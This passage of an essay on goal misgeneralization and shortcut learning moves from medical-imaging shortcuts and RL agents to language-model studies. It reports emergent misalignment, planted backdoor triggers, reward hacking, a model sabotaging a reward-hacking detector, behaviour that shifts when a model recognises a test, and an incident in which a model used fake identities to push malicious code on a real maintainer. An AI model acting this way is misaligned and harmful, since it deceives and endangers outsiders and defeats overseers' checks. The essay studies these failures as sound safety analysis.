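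The published models probably harmed few patients. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), several hospitals had installed at least one of them, but it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

Other researchers found similar failures in the published models. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three of them, which all scored above 0.93 on their usual test images but did much worse on images from elsewhere. The detector in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) had a lower score on data from its own source, 0.82, but did about as well on three outside collections, scoring between 0.79 and 0.82.

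### The same score from different models

In the medical cases, using the shortcut raised the training score because the hospital or source did help predict the label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained identically on such data should all develop the same fault. They looked for a different problem, *underspecification*, in which many different models fit the data equally well and training returns an arbitrary one.

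They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Each infected person initially infects $\beta$ others per day and remains infectious for $D$ days, so cases initially grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$. An epidemic with $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$ and one with $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$ both start growing at 0.3 per day, so the first weeks of data can't distinguish them. But the first peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%.

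D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check how a model handles specific changes. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test did little to predict its accuracy on the altered images.

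This is direct evidence that the usual test misses real differences between models. The average drop shows only that pixelated images are harder, but the wider spread shows that the copies had learned different ways of recognising images. Training had finished and every copy was tested on the same photographs, so these differences already existed before the stress test, when the copies seemed interchangeable.

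Comparing individual answers would have given some warning. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, even though their average accuracy was nearly identical. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was 26%, so many of the disagreements were between two wrong answers.

The problem persisted in a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The researchers also tested 30 versions of this model, which averaged 86.2% on the usual test with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points.

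The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the usual test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on the new one. Ten versions of a skin-disease model also seemed to vary more for one skin type, though that evidence was weaker.

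These experiments show that two systems can do equally well on the same test and still behave differently elsewhere. A proxy goal can stay hidden only if this is possible. The experiments don't identify the rule each model used or show that any model had a goal.

### Shortcuts in newer vision and medical models

Newer models still learn shortcuts, including some that people can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category and varied the share of images compressed with their category's setting. As that share rose, networks became more accurate on test images that followed the same pattern and less accurate on the original test images. The result resembles that of the pneumonia experiment, except that a person looking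 at the photographs wouldn't notice the clue.

Such links also exist naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from this collection, one with a weak link between camera settings and subject, one with the natural link and one with a strong link. The stronger the link, the more the camera settings interfered with recognition. Blurring training images, changing their colours and turning some of them grey made the networks much less sensitive to traces of the camera settings.

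Medical models have a similar weakness. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 large tissue-analysis models on images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. When the researchers linked centres to diagnoses, the models made more errors as they gained more access to technical clues.

The same review cautions that a model may contain information about the hospital without relying on it. In another experiment it describes, researchers removed most of this information from one model's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. That model evidently needed little of the hospital information to recognise disease.

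Models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports may be especially vulnerable to learning shortcuts. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) notes that an image and its report can both contain patterns from the same source, which gives the model two matching clues. Testing on held-out images is also a poor safeguard, because validation and test images often share the training data's accidental patterns, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

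Some recent systems work well at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025, and most report small drops in performance. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a chest scan system and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer system. A system for finding signs of multiple sclerosis scored 0.933 on outside data when its training included artificially generated images, and 0.836 when it didn't. Six studies are too few to show how common large drops are, and a small drop doesn't rule out a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

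### Agents that follow, fell trees and hoard shields

A classifier gives an answer and stops, while an agent takes many actions, so an agent's mistakes can look much more like the pursuit of a goal. In tests by Shah and colleagues, for example, an agent followed a misleading partner from sphere to sphere. Another team had built the agent to study how agents learn from one another and had not designed it to fail.

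The agent's reward depended only on its own visits to the spheres, not on following its partner, although it also had to predict the partner's position during training. Its partner sometimes vanished partway through a round, so the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone. But every partner it met in training knew the right order, so following one never lowered its score. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow.

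In a second example, an agent's own progress changed its environment. The agent lived on a small grid with up to 10 trees and earned a point for each tree it felled. When $n$ trees were standing, the chance that a new one would grow was

$$r=\max\left(0.000001,\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

With nine trees standing, the chance of a new tree growing is about 0.29 per step, so an agent that always leaves nine can fell about 29 trees every 100 steps. If it leaves only one, it can fell about 9. If it fells them all, it must wait a million steps on average for the next tree.

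At first the agent rarely managed to cut down a tree, and any improvement increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with both the goal of cutting trees sustainably and the goal of cutting them as fast as possible. As it became more skilled, it cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning on, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained. In versions where trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut down every tree.

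This agent never stopped learning, so it had no separate training period. Shah and colleagues treat everything it had experienced up to a given moment as its training data. The new situation, a grid with few trees, arose because the agent had become good at its task.

Their third agent collected apples for points while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed any monster it ran into. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and the extreme proxy of always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and they did almost as well as agents trained on 200-step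 games.

### When does a shortcut count as a goal?

Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the system behaved badly in the new setting, visibly kept its skills, and performed some non-trivial task almost as well as possible. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. A shortcut only has to produce bad behavior in the new setting.

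The agent that followed its partner meets all three. It steered around obstacles and stayed with its partner, so its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to follow. Unlike the network that sorted stars and moons by location, it took a long series of actions that adjusted to where its partner went and all led to the same result. Its very low score doesn't make this a goal, because that network would also get every answer wrong if the stars and moons swapped places.

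Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" more broadly and apply it to Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, with "detect the hospital" as the misgeneralized goal. This is a stretch for two reasons. The Indiana X-rays came from neither of the hospitals the detector had learned to recognise, so it is unclear what detecting the hospital well would mean there. The detector also still scored 0.815 on them, so it had learned a good deal about pneumonia.

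Unlike the CoinRun agent's training, which rewarded running to the right no more than going for the coin, the detector's training also favoured the proxy. Using the hospital an X-ray came from earned a higher score than examining the lungs alone, so the way the researchers had combined the data was partly at fault.

The agent that felled trees is a borderline case for a different reason. It may have been pursuing the goal of felling trees as fast as possible, or it may not yet have learned that they would run out. It took a long time to change its behaviour, perhaps because it lacked the skill to manage the trees, but it also had few trees left to learn from.

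Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

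## What have language models shown when their setting changed?

Many people already use large language models for real work, so evidence about them can come from ordinary use as well as from environments that researchers built to produce a failure. But their training is much harder to reconstruct than a game-playing agent's. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its developers then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. A language model's reward can't be stated in a few words, as the CoinRun agent's can, so it is hard to tell whether a bad answer goes against the training or follows from it.

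### Did the training reward the bad answer?

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store is hard to classify for this reason. One way to decide is to ask whether its raters, whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness first, would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the reward was correct and the model had learned a proxy goal. If they would have preferred the advice, the model did what its training rewarded. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have scored the advice highly and others poorly. If they were right, the reward has no definite value for this answer, and there may be no fact about whether the reward or the model's goal was at fault.

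Shah and colleagues found a clearer case by writing the task themselves. They showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, example dialogues in which an assistant asked the user for the unknown numbers in an arithmetic expression and then gave its value. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher coped well with one or three, but when there were none, it often asked a needless question first, such as what 6 was. This fit the pattern of asking something before answering, which all the examples shared. The instructions can't be blamed, because they told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the numbers. The mistake is harmless, and Gopher picked up the pattern from its input without any further training.

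### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight main questions, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile to people or otherwise contrary to what its developers wanted. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. This is probably a better estimate of how common the behaviour was, because they had picked the eight main questions by hand.

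In two control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a computer security class. Insecure code therefore produced the effect in these experiments only when the assistant writing it appeared to be deceiving its user.

The training examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user". Both rules give the same answers to the 6,000 requests but different answers to other questions, such as one about boredom. The second rule doesn't fit the security-class examples, because the assistant there does what the user wants. The original CoinRun levels were ambiguous in the same way, but the insecure-code examples taught bad behaviour from the start. The result is therefore not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which requires a correct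 reward. It still shows that a language model can learn a much broader rule than its training data requires.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, suggests that models learn the broader solution because inductive bias favours it. The researchers could get a model to misbehave on the training topic alone only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics. The broader solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances. In earlier work, the same group had produced broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, even in a model with half a billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4o has. The effect therefore doesn't depend on code or on one company's models. Experts asked beforehand had failed to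 predict the outcome of Betley and colleagues' experiment.

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding requests, some of which began with a short marker. The example responses contained insecure code when the marker was present and secure code otherwise. The model gave misaligned answers to the main questions about 50% of the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

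The researchers planted this trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that such triggers arise by accident. However, a milder dependence on the setting arose without a planted trigger. When the team fine-tuned models to continue lists of numbers using numbers with sinister associations, the models gave misaligned answers only when a question's format was similar to that of the training examples.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model. But the marker experiment is a reason for caution about this repair, because a model can behave well in every setting tested and still behave badly in another.

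### Safety training that held in chat but not in agent work

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, encountered this problem in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for instance by making a broken program pass its tests without fixing it. They gave a model written information about such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. They chose tasks on which the tricks worked.

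The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it became more misaligned on every measure the team used, although none of the coding tasks rewarded that. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, rewarding it for good answers to chat-style requests. Afterwards it behaved acceptably in chat-style tests, but much of the misalignment remained in agent tasks, where a model takes many steps with software tools. A developer who relied only on chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

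This is closer to a naturally hidden tendency than the planted marker is, because nobody taught the model to treat chats and agent tasks differently. The safety training contained too few agent tasks. More varied safety training helped, much as moving the coin in a few levels did in CoinRun. Still, the researchers had supplied the tricks and selected tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary training has this result.

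As a second remedy, the team told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. It probably works for the same reason as the security class: if the instructions permit an act, doing it is not evidence that the assistant is the kind that breaks rules. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a similar instruction to reduce the broad effects of training on insecure code. A possible weakness is that the instruction could become a trigger, so that the bad behaviour returns when a user happens to write something similar.

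### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came across an unplanned case while testing how well AI models can hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards that restrict hacking in Anthropic's generally available models were off.

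In the worst run, the testers' instructions wrongly ruled out the route by which the model was supposed to get in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report that relays Anthropic's account. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then tried to slip malicious code into a public software project whose owners had nothing to do with the test, apparently expecting a machine in the test network to download it. The model used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

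Most such exercises run on a closed network and have a permitted route to the flag, so a model that pursues the flag by any available means does nothing worse than one that pursues it within the rules. In this run, the network was not closed and there was no permitted route, so a model with the goal "get the flag" could behave differently from one with the goal "get the flag without attacking outsiders".

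The tendency was partly visible beforehand. In the system card published with Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic rated it about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on alignment. But Anthropic also noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The form this took still surprised the company. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had not seen this kind of deception aimed at real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

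Serious cases also seem to be rare. After four incidents in which a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet, Anthropic searched records of its models' other work. A Claude model reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. However, few of those transcripts may have combined a blocked task with a way to reach outsiders.

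### What changed when the target was real

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it was only mistaken about this, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code.

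Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the testing software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In a separate branch, they asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

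After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered the direct questions correctly more often than not, saying that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 replays. A model with a 10% chance of stopping in each replay would continue in all 25 only about 7% of the time ($0.9^{25}\approx0.07$), so the information probably had little effect on its conduct.

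A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. That is still too many, but the prohibition was in a summary of earlier work, and a model might give it less weight there than an instruction from the user.

Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that didn't match their answers. Of the seven models in the main comparison, six often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models, all made by Anthropic.

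In Anthropic's replays, information that real people were involved changed the model's behavior much more before the attack than once it was well under way. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real.

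The timing or the content of the edits could explain the difference. AISI's replays started when the model was about to submit the code, after much of the preparation. Anthropic's early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits added facts from which the model would have had to infer that concern. Neither set of replays varied timing and content separately.

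### Did the model think it was in a test?

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12% of answers, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although it was released that year. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They observed no clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion.

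A model that was just bad at judging the evidence should sometimes have erred in the other direction. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues infer "motivated reasoning", in which the model starts from the conclusion that lets it continue the task and shapes its argument to fit. In the replays, improving the model's stated view of the facts didn't improve its actions, which supports this inference.

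Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which an attack continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model can work for hours without considering such harm, but a direct question forces it to. For the replays without this reasoning, the explanation "it thought this was a test" attributes a belief to the model that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

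A model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its behavior. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another. It sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Its claim that the target was simulated may have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause.

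We can't entirely rule out that the models suspected a test, because the replays were simulations. If a model did, its behavior tells us less about what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. The original run doesn't have this weakness, since the maintainer and the internet connection were real.

### Persistence or a proxy goal?

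According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic hypothesizes that the model has a kind of "momentum" and tends to carry on with a course of action once it has started. This fits the finding that the model very rarely stops late in the attack, but it doesn't explain why the model starts.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether models would start an attack on an outsider. They used 100 new simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts but no such attack under way. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and classified the main reason each model gave when it didn't go through with an attack.

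| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
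| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's 60% is hard to explain as the model continuing an attack already in progress. Being blocked on the task could still have contributed, because every scenario began with failures.

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw no workable way to proceed. A lack of skill or opportunity can hide a tendency, just as a lack of situations that separate the proxy goal from the intended one can. A more capable model with the same tendency would show it. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, since the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

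Mythos 5's behaviour fits a goal like "complete the assigned task by any route that nobody has explicitly forbidden". It changed methods when one failed, which a simple habit of repeating itself wouldn't produce. It mostly obeyed a direct prohibition but ignored facts that implied one. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the bias in its reasoning probably helps it complete tasks, although they find this hard to analyse.

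This may or may not be goal misgeneralization. If training rewarded the model only when it finished tasks within their limits, and those tasks never involved outsiders, then the reward was correct but failed to rule out "finish the task" as a proxy goal. But Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, regardless of the evidence, when this helps them complete tasks. In that case, the reward would be at least partly at fault. They also suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would match what MacDiarmid and colleagues found with chat-style safety training.

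The newer Claude models attack far less, but they also raise the possibility that they are in an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the simulated challenges. They don't settle the question, because the improvement could come from better goals or from better recognition of tests. AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained any of these models, so it couldn't check whether Mythos 5 was ever rewarded in training for going outside its limits to complete a task.

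## Which changes expose a proxy goal, and how long can it stay hidden?

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in an exercise where, unlike in most, the network was open and there was no permitted route to the flag. Other proxy goals became visible after different changes, which fall into five kinds.

| Change | Earlier case |
|---|---|
| The cue and the goal come apart | Researchers moved the coin away from the wall in CoinRun |
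| The cue becomes stronger than any met before | Songbirds chose a dummy egg too big to sit on |
| A new means supplies the cue without the goal | Saccharin tastes sweet but provides almost no energy |
| The agent's own abilities grow and widen its options | The tree-felling agent became skilled enough to clear its grid |
| Oversight or the setting changes | A model with chat-style safety training still misbehaved in agent tasks |

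In a broad sense, the cue stops matching the goal in all five rows, as it does in every trap according to the review *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. The rows differ in what causes the mismatch, which affects how easily anyone could foresee it. Nobody can list everything that people might invent, so a new invention is harder to foresee than a game object moving away from a wall, which the designer can include in a list of possible changes.

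Yong and colleagues sort evolutionary mismatches differently and include cues that become weaker. For example, frogs in urban wetlands hear thinner choruses than frogs in natural ponds, which impairs their breeding. Yong and colleagues put normal responses that turn harmful, such as migrating thrushes flying into windows, in a separate group. But the thrushes would also fit the third row of the table, because a window looks like open air but blocks flight, much as a diet drink tastes sweet but lacks energy.

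Several changes can occur in one place. Insects steer by the moon, and street lamps resemble it. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017) point out in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context in the formation of ecological traps* that lamplight also becomes polarised when it reflects off asphalt, so a lit road looks like a pond to insects.

### Changes that do no harm

Many changes don't expose a proxy goal. If a CoinRun level gets new scenery but the coin stays by the wall, running to the right is still the best policy. Other changes separate the proxy from the intended goal but do little harm, as when Gopher asked a needless question before doing a sum. A change can even make the proxy useful again. In a famine, a strong liking for sugar would again lead people to energy they need.

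A proxy goal can also stay harmless while the agent lacks the skill or tools to act on it, as may have been true of GPT-5.5 in the simulated hacking challenges.

### Changes that come from the agent itself

Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, and the agent had no part in it. But an agent can itself bring about new means and new abilities by pursuing its proxy.

People who want sweetness have a reason to look for cheaper and more convenient sources of it. They can drop anything that the intended goal needs but the proxy doesn't. Ripe fruit provides sweetness and energy but takes work to find, while a saccharin tablet provides only sweetness and takes no work. People made saccharin and contraceptives themselves, unlike jewel beetles, which were fooled by bottles they didn't make. For this reason, Yong and colleagues suggest that humans may be more prone to mismatch than other animals.

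OpenAI found a similar substitution in the language model GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls this "calculator hacking". OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, so the reward was probably flawed, but a model with a proxy goal could find such a substitute in the same way.

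An agent can change its surroundings as it becomes more skilled, even if it invents nothing. The tree-felling agent encountered an empty grid only once it could fell trees quickly, and the shield-collecting agent encountered a world without monsters only after destroying them all. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that users may also adapt to what a new language model can do, which changes the requests it receives.

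Leaving the environment unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee that a proxy will stay hidden. An agent's good record from when it was less capable covers only the situations it could reach, or that people gave it, at the time.

### The wait when nothing changes

How long a proxy stays hidden is easiest to calculate if the environment stays the same. Suppose that each use of a system has the same small probability $p$ of being a distinguishing situation, independently of every other use, and that the system then visibly pursues the proxy. The probability that this first happens on use number $k$ is

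$$(1-p)^{k-1}\,p$$

and the average wait is $1/p$ uses.

If $p$ is one in a million, the average wait is a million uses. That is about 137 years for someone who uses the system 20 times a day, but 2.4 hours for a service with ten million uses a day. How long the proxy stays hidden in calendar time therefore depends heavily on how often the system is used.

Individual waits vary a lot around this average. The probability of getting through $N$ uses without a distinguishing situation is

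$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

After $1/p$ uses, there is still a 37% chance that none has occurred. After $3/p$ uses, the chance is 5%.

The last figure gives an upper limit on $p$ after a clean record. If $p$ were greater than about $3/N$, $N$ clean trials in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call $3/N$ the upper 95% bound and the calculation the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

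For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03%. At ten million uses a day, that allows up to 3,000 cases daily. A developer would need 30 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one case a day.

The bound is a ceiling, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Standard methods that start from no particular knowledge of $p$ also disagree. After $N$ clean trials, two common ones estimate $p$ as $1/(N+2)$ and $0.5/(N+1)$. With 10,000 tests, these give about 1,000 and 500 cases a day, respectively. The paper recommends using whatever else is known about the event, since a clean record alone can't determine $p$.

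### What counts as a separate test

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same mix of situations as real use. Ten thousand answers to one question don't meet this condition, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows for harmful requests to language models.

They first gave five small models 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B built its answers from its most probable words, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

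The researchers then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording. The riskiest rewording had a 19% chance. A tester could have sampled 10,000 harmless answers to the original wording and still known almost nothing about how Phi-4 would answer that rewording.

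### Why the bound fails after a shift

The probability $p$ describes a system together with a mix of situations. If $D(x)$ is the share of uses that involve situation $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that the system visibly pursues the proxy in that situation, then

$$p=\sum_x D(x)\,q(x)$$

Clean tests limit this sum. They don't limit $q(x)$ in a situation that is rare or absent in testing.

Suppose one kind of situation makes up 1 in 10,000 uses during testing, and the system pursues the proxy in 90% of those cases. Then $p$ is 0.00009, and a run of 10,000 tests has about a 41% chance of never showing the proxy behavior. If a new product feature turns this situation into half of all uses, $p$ rises to 0.45. At ten million uses a day, the system goes from pursuing the proxy 900 times a day to 4.5 million times, although the system itself hasn't changed. This change in how often the situation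 occurs is the shift from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ in the training theorem, from the tester's point of view.

A limit on $p$ survives only if there is also a limit on the shift. If no situation becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in testing, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$p'=\sum_x D'(x)\,q(x)\ \le\ k\sum_x D(x)\,q(x)=k\,p$$

so the upper bound becomes $3k/N$. With 10,000 clean tests and $k=10$, it is 0.3%. For a situation that never occurs in testing, no finite $k$ is large enough.

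Moving a model from testing to real use can itself be a shift. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean test record limits $p$ only for situations it takes to be tests.

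### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Even when a model passes a test on every prompt in a sample, some prompts bring it closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They used the pattern of these probabilities in the sample to predict how high the probability would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

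They converted each elicitation probability $p_e$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p_e)$. For the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a sample and extended it.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be about −2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. An exponent of −1.78 is a probability of about 1.7%, even though no prompt in the original sample had a probability close to that.

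Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

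They also forecast whether instructions from app developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in a sample made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for a simpler method. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it would do in a real task.

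Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

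The correction depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse. A model altered to comply with harmful requests might never show the proxy goal that a tester needs to find.

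A different method starts with a random set of prompts and moves in stages towards those that produce worse behaviour. If a tenth of prompts reach a first level of severity, a tenth of those reach a second, and a quarter of those reach the target, the overall probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.25=0.0025$. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to study runaway answers in 12 models and endless repetition in ten of them. They needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. But the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they caution against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

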